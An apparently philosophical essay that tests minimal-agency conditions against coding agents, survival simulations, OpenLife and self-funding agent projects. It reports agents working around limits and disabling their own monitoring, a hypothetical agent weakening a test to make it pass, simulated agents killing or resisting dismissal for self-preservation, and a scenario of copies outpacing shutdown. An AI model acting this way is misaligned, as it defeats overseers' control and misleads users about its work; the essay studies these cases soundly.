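A more serious difficulty is that the agent's environment includes the developer, who can interrupt the agent, change its permissions, take away a tool or rewrite its standing instructions between runs. According to the 2009 account, the environment typically doesn't modulate the coupling, but here it does so all the time. As with the fetus and its mother, it makes sense to apply the definition twice, once with the agent as S and once with the developer as S. Both modulate the coupling, but the developer can change nearly everything in the table, while the agent can change only part of it.

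### Changes that nobody asked for

The developer asked the agent to look after the change until her colleagues approved it, so she was in effect asking for some schedule, but not for a note about the database. Setting the schedule can still count as the agent's action, as writing the note can, just as a diver still acts when she dives because her coach told her to.

Unrequested changes are better evidence, because the request doesn't contain their content. But the user isn't the only one who gives the agent instructions. Anthropic warns users that if the agent follows a rule they didn't write, such as adding a line that credits itself as co-author, the rule may have come from text that the scaffold inserted. The bookshop's developer might be surprised by the note, but the product was designed to save such notes. To find out how much came from the session itself, a researcher would have to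 remove the inserted text, rerun the task and see whether the agent still saved a note.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) reported in October 2026 that agents had altered or worked around limits set for them. OpenAI reported the same kind of behaviour that month, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). These are good cases of asymmetry, since people had meant those limits to belong to Q but not to p. They don't show that the agents had norms of their own, because an agent could do the same while pursuing a task somebody had given it.

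### Whether the loop is a forbidden controller

Barandiaran and colleagues ruled out modulation by a subsystem that follows a fixed norm regardless of the state of the rest of the system. The loop program appears to be such a subsystem, because it repeats the same few operations whether the agent is repairing a bookshop or deleting it.

But the loop program only passes text to the model and carries out the request that comes back, so it is more like a nerve than a controller. The limits around it do regulate by a fixed norm. They include the maximum number of turns, the length at which the scaffold starts to summarize, and the hooks. These are external constraints in the sense the 2009 account describes, so when one of them ends a session, the agent has not stopped itself. By contrast, a session ends because of its own state when the model replies without requesting a tool.

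The weights are in effect one enormous fixed rule for turning text into more text, and they produce every choice in the trace. The account allows this, because it excludes only rules that ignore the system's current state, and the model's output depends on everything in the session. The same weights produced a 10-minute interval in the afternoon and an hour-long one in the evening. An animal's nervous system also follows fixed physical laws from moment to moment. The weights can't respond to how the agent itself is faring, because nothing in the trace makes it fare well or badly, but that objection concerns the normativity condition.

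### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

If a fixed loop were the obstacle, an agent could remove it by rewriting the loop, and researchers have built agents that do this. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known one. The name refers to the Gödel machine, an earlier theoretical design that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are rarely available, so Zhang and colleagues tested the changes instead.

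The experimenters started with a simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files. The agent examined its own code and a record of its failures, proposed an improvement and wrote a modified version of itself. The experimenters' program tested the new version on programming tasks and added it to an archive if it could still edit code. The program then picked a version from the archive, not always the best one, and repeated the process. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the share of tasks solved rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

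The agents had changed their tools and their ways of working. One version could view part of a file instead of all of it, and replace a single passage instead of rewriting the whole file. Others made several attempts at a repair and chose among them. The underlying model's weights and the procedure for choosing which version to modify next stayed fixed. People had chosen the tasks and the scoring.

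Later systems loosened some of this. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) selected which version to modify by how well its descendants had done, but people designed that rule too. *Hyperagents* (2026) put the procedure for making modifications inside the program that the agent could edit. According to *Code as Agent Harness*, a 2026 survey, coding agents write more and more of the code that surrounds them, but a larger system designed by people still determines which of that code may run and which is kept.

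In the equations, these agents have a much larger p, because p includes the scaffold itself. This increases their asymmetry, but it adds less to their individuality than the phrase "self-modifying" suggests. The agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* writes a changed copy of itself, and the original stays intact and available in the archive. This is closer to breeding than to metabolism, because the agent isn't repairing itself to keep running.

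Versions that can't edit code drop out, which resembles a viability condition, because a lineage of such agents continues only as long as its members keep the ability that produces new members. However, a program checks for this ability and leaves versions without it out of the archive, under a rule the experimenters wrote. The versions themselves don't fall apart. The norm also has to be the lineage's own, but the score that decides which changes count as improvements is a benchmark.

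### Whose standard a failed test is

In the bookshop example, the agent made one correction, found that a test was still failing, and made another without being prompted. Barandiaran and Almendros had worried that without a person in the conversation, small errors would build up until, for example, cake mixture ended up in the fridge. If each step has a 98% chance of going right, the chance of completing 50 steps without an error is only 36%. Tests let the agent detect errors and correct them, so it doesn't need to get every step right the first time.

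The repair even follows the pattern that enactivists expect of an action. Barandiaran and colleagues quote Di Paolo's four-phase description, in which a system senses a negative tendency, activates a response, overturns the tendency and then lets the response subside. A failing test, two edits, a clean run and the end of the session fit these phases well. Barandiaran and colleagues also allow that a tension or imbalance that doesn't directly threaten the system's existence can trigger an action, as long as dealing with it helps to avert more direct threats.

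A defender could add that an agent can apply standards that the tests don't contain. It might notice that no test covers an order of £49.99 and write one, or tidy up confusing code that already works, even though the developer mentioned neither. The developer does the same kind of thing herself, and her standards are her own even though, like the violinist's, they came from teachers.

But on the 2009 account, both the norm and the compensation have to come from within the agent. The coding agent clearly produces the compensation, since nobody told it to swap the two calculations. But the developer set the norm. If she had written a test requiring postage on an order of exactly £50, the agent would have made the program charge it. The unrequested test for £49.99 is a harder case, because that standard came from training rather than the task. Even so, failing to meet it would not affect the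 weights, the notes or the session's own record, whereas the developer's working life would suffer if she abandoned her standards.

The difference shows when a system satisfies the measure but not the need behind it. Suppose the agent makes the failing test pass by weakening the test. All the tests now pass, but a customer with a £50 order still pays postage. The need behind the tests is the bookshop's, so the developer and the customer lose by this, but the agent doesn't. A bacterium that swims towards a chemical it can't use as food makes a similar mistake, but it will starve there, because its need for sugar doesn't depend on what its sensors register.

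Developers have been handing more of the process over to their agents. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (de Oliveira and Segner) arranges the kinds of loop by what the user hands over. In the simplest, she hands over the checking of the work. In the next, she states what would count as finished, for example a score of 90 for the speed and quality of the shop's home page, and a second model sends the agent back to work until it reaches that score or runs out of attempts. In later kinds, she hands over the decision about when to start, and finally the writing of each prompt. At every stage the agent does more to apply the standards, but a person still supplies them, and even the most independent kind of loop runs until somebody turns it off.

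The bookshop's agent doesn't meet the normativity condition because it has nothing to lose by failing. It would have something to lose if it had to maintain its own supply of money or computing power.

### Persistence and independence as engineering measures

People who manage coding agents often also need to know how persistently an agent will pursue a goal and how rarely it will stop to ask. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose measuring agency separately from intelligence, along three dimensions. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system sticks to its ways of doing things across tasks. Independent operation is how far it gets without asking a person. Goal persistence is how well it keeps to a goal when its first approach fails.

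The bookshop's agent would score highly on the last two, since it tried again after the second failure and never asked for help. Its unrequested tidying would count towards the first. Boddy and Joseph propose training simple classifiers to measure each dimension from the model's internal activity rather than its behaviour, because an agent might behave differently when observed. "Agency sliders", as they call them, would then shift that activity up or down to a chosen level. Regulators could limit the settings by industry, or insurers could charge more for higher ones. Boddy and Joseph say the scheme still needs testing.

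Preference rigidity comes closest to a norm of the system's own, since it refers to standards that an agent brings to a task rather than takes from it. But it is still very different from such a norm. If the sliders work, an engineer could raise or lower an agent's persistence, and nothing about the agent's own continuation would make either setting better or worse for it. A biologist could presumably also alter a hungry bacterium's chemistry so that it gave up searching for food sooner, but the bacterium would then be more likely to starve.

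Whether an agent pursues its own goal or somebody else's hardly matters to regulators, because deleting the shop's records does as much damage either way. A measure of persistence may help to predict that damage. Boddy and Joseph don't claim that their three dimensions are sufficient for agency, and an agent could score high on all of them while failing two of the three conditions from 2009.

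## Language-model agents that stop when their energy or money runs out

The bookshop's coding agent lost nothing when a repair failed, and Barandiaran and Almendros made the same complaint about ChatGPT. If these systems lack only something at stake, supplying it seems simple. A designer can give the agent a budget, deduct from it for what the agent does, and end the agent when nothing is left. The agent would then have to keep finding or earning more, as a bacterium has to keep finding sugar. Since 2025 several groups have built agents like this, first in simulations, where the budget is a number called energy, and then on the open internet, where it is money.

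### Eight models on a grid

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language-model agents on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and stepping onto an energy source added 50. The program removed any agent whose energy reached zero. Agents could also give energy to a neighbour, kill a neighbour and take its energy, or use 150 units to produce a new agent. At each step, the model received a description of the agent's surroundings, its energy level and its notes from the last three steps, then generated its reasoning and next action. Masumori and Ikegami told the agents in the prompt that they would die if their energy ran out, but didn't instruct them to survive.

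In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy source anywhere. An agent that stood still could last 20 steps. Killing its neighbour could at most double that. The agent couldn't know this, because it saw only the squares around it. Masumori and Ikegami ran the test with eight models, first with the standard prompt and then with an extra sentence saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game.

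| Model | Attacked, standard prompt | Shared, standard prompt | Attacked, game prompt | Shared, game prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
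| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Masumori and Ikegami don't state how many trials they used for each percentage. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the standard deviations they give for the number of gifts also fit six trials. So GPT-4o probably attacked in five of six trials with the standard prompt and one of six with the game prompt. If the extra sentence made no difference, and six of the twelve trials would have included an attack either way, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 8% of the time. With eight models in the table, one such result isn't strong evidence that the sentence had an effect.

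They also concluded that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model versions they used date from October 2024 to May 2025, so the results may not hold for models from late 2026.

In a second test, Masumori and Ikegami examined whether agents would risk death to complete a task. They told an agent to fetch treasure to the north within 20 steps, along a route that was either safe or led through poison. In the poison version, the prompt warned that stepping on the poison meant dying soon. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied when the route was safe, but only 33.3% of the time when it led through poison. GPT-4o-mini's compliance fell from 50% to 33.3%. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied in both versions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash complied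 83.3% of the time in the poison version.

Masumori and Ikegami read the refusals as self-preservation overriding the task. But an agent that cared only about the treasure would also have had a reason to avoid the poison, because it couldn't fetch the treasure if it died. The models that always complied got an average of 6.7 squares north, compared with about 13 or 14 on the safe route, which suggests that the poison usually stopped them. A cleaner test would let the agent deliver the treasure before dying.

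### What one sentence changed

Masumori and Ikegami took GPT-4o's response to the game prompt as a sign that its aggression "may reflect genuine survival instincts", and not just an attempt to win. It is at least as plausible that the aggression reflects the model's training text rather than survival instincts. That text contains many stories in which a starving character kills for food, and a prompt about dying and killing resembles the opening of one. The extra sentence in the game prompt makes it resemble the rules of a game, which usually leads to different behaviour.

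Either way, the sentence didn't change the agent's situation. The agent still had 20 units, lost them at the same rate and disappeared at zero. Similarly, describing a bacterium's dish differently doesn't reduce its need for sugar. In Barandiaran and Egbert's terms for the bacterium, the sentence affected how far GPT-4o followed a norm of survival, but it couldn't affect whether the energy rule had established one.

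People also behave differently when they learn that something is a game. A soldier takes risks in a training exercise that she would never take in battle, because she knows the bullets are blanks. An agent that really valued its existence might well calm down on hearing that its death wasn't real, so sensitivity to framing can't show by itself that the norm is borrowed. But the soldier has a life outside the exercise, which she protects in battle, whereas the grid-world agent has nothing outside the simulation to be reassured about.

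The differences between the models in the table are more informative. Eight models faced the same energy rule, and some killed, some gave their energy away and some did neither. This doesn't prove that the agents had no norms of their own, since an organism can fail to follow its own norms, but it suggests that the models' training, not the energy rule, determined what the agents pursued. Masumori and Ikegami likewise attribute the survival-oriented behaviour to the human writing the models were trained on, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive.

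*Survive at All Costs* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In its main case study, a financial agent that behaves well under normal conditions starts to misbehave when told it will be dismissed if the company keeps losing money. The study links this misbehaviour to a self-preservation trait, which appears as a pattern in the model's internal activity and which engineers might be able to weaken. If a model has that trait before anyone gives it a budget, the norm doesn't come from the budget.

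### Later survival simulations

No direct replication of the grid-world study seems to have appeared by December 2026, but several groups have built similar worlds. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet die when their food runs out, and the prompt again contains no advice on how to survive. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents know their remaining energy and lifespan, and can convert energy into offspring that inherit their personality traits with small changes. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) let agents take resources in a way that harmed humans. Some models hardly ever did so, while others did it up to 36 times in a single simulation, even when resources were abundant, which suggests that need was not driving the behaviour.

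Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, tied the budget more closely to what a language model actually does. Their agents pay for every token they generate, including the ones they use for thinking:

energy cost = 0.015 × tokens × √(model size in billions of weights)

A model with 4 billion weights loses 30 units of energy per 1,000 tokens, and one with 9 billion loses 45. An agent gains 200, 500 or 800 units for answering an exam question correctly, depending on its difficulty, and nothing for a wrong answer. So the smaller model can use about 6,700 tokens on an easy question before it loses more energy than a correct answer provides, and the larger one about 4,400. In the basic competitive version, the three smallest of the five models stayed active for all 30 rounds in every run. The two larger models used more energy than they gained, even when Hansen and colleagues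 removed the energy charge for size.

Unlike Masumori and Ikegami, Hansen and colleagues told the agents that staying active was their main motivation. They also told each agent to maximize either its own energy or the group's total. With the group goal, agents donated energy to restart others that had run out, and sometimes shut down themselves as a result. When Hansen and colleagues added a way to sabotage others that took little energy, agents rarely used it under either goal. Here again, what an agent did about its energy depended heavily on a sentence somebody else had written. Hansen and colleagues say they use "survival" only by analogy.

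### OpenLife

In a simulation, the experimenters decide what energy is and where it comes from. Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) moved the idea to the open internet in *OpenLife*. They cite the three conditions from 2009 and want an agent that meets them by generating norms from what it needs to persist. They think coding agents such as Claude Code don't do this, because people set the tasks and judge the results.

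Masumori and colleagues ran six agents for about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026. Two used Claude Sonnet 4.6, two used Gemini 3.1 Pro, one used GPT-5.4 and one used Gemma 4, which ran locally. A timer woke each agent at intervals. The model started every session without memory, so the software loaded files in which the agent had described who it was and how it meant to act. The agent could rewrite these files, so each session shaped the next. Other programs stored memories, suggested things to do and tracked the budget. Each call to the model reduced the budget, and the researchers treated an empty budget as death.

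Early on, the timer woke the first agent every five minutes. Dozens of times a night, at a few cents each time, the agent woke only to go back to sleep, which used up most of its daily budget. Masumori and colleagues lengthened the interval, and the agent named itself sami and rewrote its identity file around a greeting to the next self that would wake up. The researchers later let the agents set the interval themselves.

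The agents began with a fixed balance of $600 and were supposed to run until it was gone. None earned enough to continue. From 9 May, Masumori and colleagues kept them going with a basic income of $15 a day. They attribute the low earnings to the agents being poor at finding useful work for themselves, and to the phone checks and tests designed to exclude programs that make it hard for an agent to open an account or get paid online. On day 85 a stranger paid $5, a third of one day's income, for a book of essays that sami had compiled and published.

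*79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, which the agent wrote as samiopenlife, gives different figures, including a budget of $30 a day and a payment of $50 for building a bot in its second week. The $2,370 is exactly 79 times $30, so it seems to have been calculated from the daily budget rather than added up from actual bills. Masumori and colleagues, who kept budget logs, call the $5 the first income that any of the agents earned outside an assigned task. Their figures are probably more reliable, but on either account nearly all the money came from people.

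### Measuring spontaneity and difference

Masumori and colleagues sorted about 10,500 chat messages into reactions and spontaneous messages. A message counted as a reaction if a person or another agent had posted in the previous 15 minutes. In the first weeks nearly all the messages were reactions, but spontaneous ones later dominated.

The steepest rise followed a change to the agents' standing instructions. The instructions in OpenClaw, the software OpenLife is built on, described the agent as a personal assistant and included a clause that began "You have no independent goals" and ruled out self-preservation. In late April, Masumori and colleagues deleted the clause, described the agent as artificial life and relabelled the speakers in its transcripts as "self" and "other". They acknowledge that they can't separate what emerged by itself from the effect of the new wording. As with the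 game prompt, the budget worked the same way before and after the change, so the new wording could explain behaviour that looks like a response to need.

One weakness of the measure is that it counts a message as spontaneous if the chat has been quiet for 16 minutes, even when the agent posted it after a routine wake-up by a timer. This happens more often when the chat is quieter. The agents posted less after 9 May, which could have kept the spontaneous share high even if what prompted them to post had not changed.

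To find out whether the agents were becoming different from one another, Masumori and colleagues turned each piece of an agent's writing into a list of 768 numbers that represents its content. They then calculated a silhouette score, which compares two distances:

score = (distance to the nearest other agent's writing − distance to the agent's own other writing) ÷ the larger of the two

A text scores 0.2 if its average distance is 0.4 from the rest of its author's writing and 0.5 from the writing of the nearest other agent. If the agents were interchangeable, the average score would be about zero. For unprompted writing, the average score rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May, then settled well above where it had started. In the shared chat, it stayed near zero.

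Masumori and colleagues call this individuation, but say it reflects what each agent is concerned with rather than a stable personality. It has little to do with the individuality condition, because two newspapers would also score well if one covered football and the other finance, without either drawing its own boundary. Part of the difference may also come from the underlying models, though comparing the two agents on Claude, or the two on Gemini, would control for this.

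They don't present any of this as a living system. They claim "neither closure nor autopoiesis", and write that the agents don't yet sustain themselves and that people set up the accounts, repaired failures and could halt any agent.

### Automaton and the self-sovereign agent

Conway Research makes bolder claims for *Automaton*, an open-source project it advertises as "the first AI that can earn its own existence". Each automaton has a cryptocurrency wallet, from which it pays for its own computing. As the balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops inessential tasks, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. It can edit its own code, and a successful automaton can pay for a copy of itself and give the copy some starting money. An automaton's creator writes its first instructions and can top up its funds. The automaton can't edit the project's three laws, which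 require it to accept death rather than do harm.

This describes a design, not a result. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with the project's creator, comes closer to describing what happened. Wen said in February 2026 that thousands of automatons were running, but was vague about how any of them made money. Wen also described loading $1,000 of server credit at a time, watching the agents use it up within minutes, and reaching the limit on personal credit cards. If that account is accurate, a person was paying for at least some of the automatons' computing.

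Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, analyse where such projects could lead. They define a self-sovereign agent as one that keeps itself running by acquiring and spending resources, without continuing human involvement, and they describe four levels on the way there:

1. A human sponsor pays for the agent and can end it by switching it off.
2. The agent's expected income covers its costs, including model calls, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts.
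3. The agent starts new copies of itself faster than anyone shuts them down.
4. The agent also changes its strategies and code to keep up with a changing environment.

Qu and colleagues think the necessary technology already exists in pieces, but accept that no full example exists. OpenLife's agents had wallets and budgets but never got past the first level of Qu and colleagues' scale, because their income didn't cover their costs. Wen's account doesn't establish that any automaton got further.

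Qu and colleagues also assume that a developer chooses the agent's highest goal, such as long-term survival or steady income, and that the agent doesn't change it. But a system can have the goal of surviving without needing to survive. The developer could instead tell the same agent to spend its money as fast as possible, and nothing about how the agent is organized would make that instruction a mistake.

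### What the agents can change

Interactional asymmetry is the easiest of the three conditions for these agents to meet. An OpenLife agent can change when it wakes, what it reads on waking, and whom it trusts. After one agent ran a command using a key that a stranger had emailed, the agents began keeping a trust level for each contact. They also designed a system for vouching for one another by signing records of each other's memories. Masumori and colleagues didn't assign these changes, which affect all the agents' later dealings. An automaton can even change its own program while running.

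But some of the regulation may not come from the agent. Conway Research's code includes a separate credit monitor and a low-compute mode. If that code switches an automaton to a cheaper model whenever its balance falls below a fixed amount, the switch resembles the valve on a pressure cooker. An agent that checked its balance and decided to take on less ambitious work would be a better example of modulation.

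### A need or a rule

The normativity condition is met only if running out of budget is bad for the agent because of how the agent is organized, and not only because somebody has decided to remove it. In the grid world, somebody wrote a line of the program that removes an agent when its energy reaches zero. Without that line, the agent would keep working just as well at minus 50, and an agent with 1 unit left already moves and reasons as well as one with 300. In the metabolism that Barandiaran and Egbert modelled, a shortage slows the process that would correct it, so the point of no return doesn't need a separate rule to enforce it.

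The simulated habit's movements and nodes renewed each other. The grid-world agent's actions bring in energy, but the energy only keeps the removal rule from applying. A defender can still reply, as for the habit, that the program's rules are the physics of the agent's world, but this difference makes the reply weaker here.

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, take the opposite view and count the grid-world agents as precarious, because acting uses up energy and the agents die when their energy reaches zero. They define an artificial system as precarious if it regulates the conditions it needs to continue, those conditions can fail, its actions affect whether they fail, and changes in its prospects alter its later behaviour. They call this synthetic precariousness and offer it as a working criterion for engineers.

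The criterion seems too easy to meet. Suppose an engineer fits a thermostat with a small explosive that destroys it if the room falls below 15°C. The thermostat's switching now affects whether it survives, and it turns the heating on as the temperature drops towards that limit. It has something to lose, but it does nothing to maintain its parts, and the engineer chose the limit and could have picked 10°C instead. The 2009 definition excludes the thermostat because it requires a system to specify for itself the conditions it depends on.

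Money is a harder case, because somebody has to pay Anthropic or Google for the calls, and no researcher can abolish that cost. But the calls go through no matter who pays, and the researchers chose to charge them to the agent's own balance. When it became clear that the agents couldn't earn enough, the researchers changed the arrangement and the agents carried on. For the agent whose model ran locally, the charge was presumably even more of a bookkeeping convention.

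A self-funding agent, at the second of Qu and colleagues' levels, would have a much better case. Its work would bring in money, the money would buy computing, and the computing would let it keep working. Each would stop without the others, like the heart and the lungs. The bookshop agent's series of wake-ups also renewed itself, but that agent chose its intervals to suit the review, whereas a self-funding agent would have to choose its work, model and spending to keep the loop going. Nobody has yet shown a language-model agent that sustains this loop for long.

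Even then, the loop would keep the agent running without maintaining its weights, files or chips. A vending machine whose takings paid for its electricity and for the person who refills it would have a similar loop. To say that the agent had become an individual, we would have to identify it with the process of running and treat the weights, files and chips as part of its surroundings, as sunlight is for a plant. We could do that, but it has an odd consequence when the money runs out.

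### Starting again from the same files

On that choice, the individual ends when the agent stops running, but everything that made it the agent it was remains on disk. If someone pays, the agent resumes. Few people would then say that sami had died and a different agent had taken its name, especially since sami already starts every session by reading files an earlier session left. Its greeting to its next self would work as well after a year without funds as after a night.

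The same is true of the simulated agents. When a grid-world agent dies, the program discards its position, its energy level and three steps of notes. The model that produced its behaviour is unchanged, and may also be running the agent that killed it. In the Energy Society, a donation restarts an agent that has run out of energy. OpenLife's agents designed a restart procedure in which the group agrees that an agent's host computer has failed, then allows an encrypted copy of the agent to move elsewhere.

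Chen and Chen accept that it matters whether an agent can be restarted. They built a simulated agent that learns which ways of speaking make a partner more willing to protect it. Its choice of words affected its own future when damage to its body carried over from one encounter to the next. When they reset the body, its words still influenced the partner but no longer affected how long it would last. They classify a system as partly precarious if its death is only an event within a repeated game. By the same reasoning, the word "death" overstates what is at stake for an agent that anyone can restart unchanged.

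Deleting an agent's files when its balance reached zero would make the loss permanent. But the agent would then be like the thermostat with the explosive, because its files would be in no danger until somebody decided to destroy them.

### Identity files and memory

Self-written identity files are a more interesting candidate for something an agent maintains. Masumori and colleagues describe a limited loop in which the agent rewrites the files that shape its next self. To meet the criterion from simulated habits, the identity file would have to fade if someone stopped sami from editing it and left everything else running. But the file would stay exactly as it was, because it doesn't need rewriting to last.

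The memory system does better, at least in principle. After about ten weeks, sami's memory held about 2,700 statements and names, linked by about 10,200 connections. A background process keeps adjusting the connections and removing some of them, so a theme that sami stopped pursuing might lose its connections. A researcher could test this by blocking one regular activity, such as writing essays, while the background process continued, and checking whether the connected memories thinned out and then recovered once the essays resumed. Masumori and colleagues report no such test. If the memories did thin out and recover, they would resemble a simulated habit, but a researcher would still have to show that the agent regulates its dealings with the world in order to keep them.

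The contents of the files are weak evidence of a self. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) analysed 122,438 posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, about five days after it opened. Identity and consciousness were already among the main themes. They attribute this talk partly to narrative coherence, the tendency to keep a character consistent. A message to one's next self may likewise be what a language model writes when its instructions describe it as artificial life.

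### Supplies and upkeep

These objections may seem to hold machines to a standard that organisms don't meet either. Barandiaran and colleagues themselves wrote that living systems permanently need matter and energy from outside. A kitten depends on its mother's milk, and most people depend on farmers for food. It would be unfair to fail an OpenLife agent just because somebody else pays for its electricity.

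Some critics say that a language model can't be alive because it needs machines and code that it didn't make, and so isn't self-sustaining. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026), Hintze replies that no known organism builds itself entirely from scratch. People need amino acids that their bodies can't produce, and a virus relies on a host cell for its whole metabolism and all the machinery that copies it.

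Hintze also built small language models that reproduce with the help of surrounding software. The simplest has about 1.2 million weights and has memorized a program 1,791 bytes long. The model writes out the program and the software runs it. The program then trains a new model on its own text. Hintze followed one line for three generations and sampled 20 offspring in each. The number of exact copies was 14 in the first generation, 15 in the second and 14 in the third. The others had errors that broke the program. In a version with extra text that the program ignores, some errors were harmless, and later generations inherited them.

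Hintze is right that outside supply doesn't count against a system. But the experiments test a Darwinian definition of life, which requires a system to reproduce and evolve, while minimal agency depends on how a system keeps itself going. A mule feeds itself and heals even though it can rarely have offspring, whereas one of Hintze's models can have offspring but, once trained, is a file that lasts without doing anything. The virus doesn't help the case for agency either, since it does nothing to maintain itself outside a cell and would probably fail the three conditions.

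The relevant difference is what a system does with its supplies. Someone who eats beans breaks down the protein and uses the pieces to rebuild muscle, which constantly wears out. An OpenLife agent buys finished calculations from a company that maintains the model and the chips. The money keeps the agent running, but the agent doesn't use any of it to repair itself, because none of its parts depend on the agent for repair.

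The difference isn't absolute. A patient on dialysis also pays for a finished service, although the rest of the patient's body goes on rebuilding itself. And an agent could take over more of its own upkeep. Hintze points out that language models already write some of the code and training data used to make language models, and calls this a first step towards producing their own components. An agent that replaced its failing disks, moved to new servers before the old ones closed and retrained its weights when they no longer suited the work it depended on would be doing a good deal of what a cell does. For that to be self-maintenance in the enactive sense, those parts would have to deteriorate without the agent's work, whereas in current systems engineers keep backups to prevent this.
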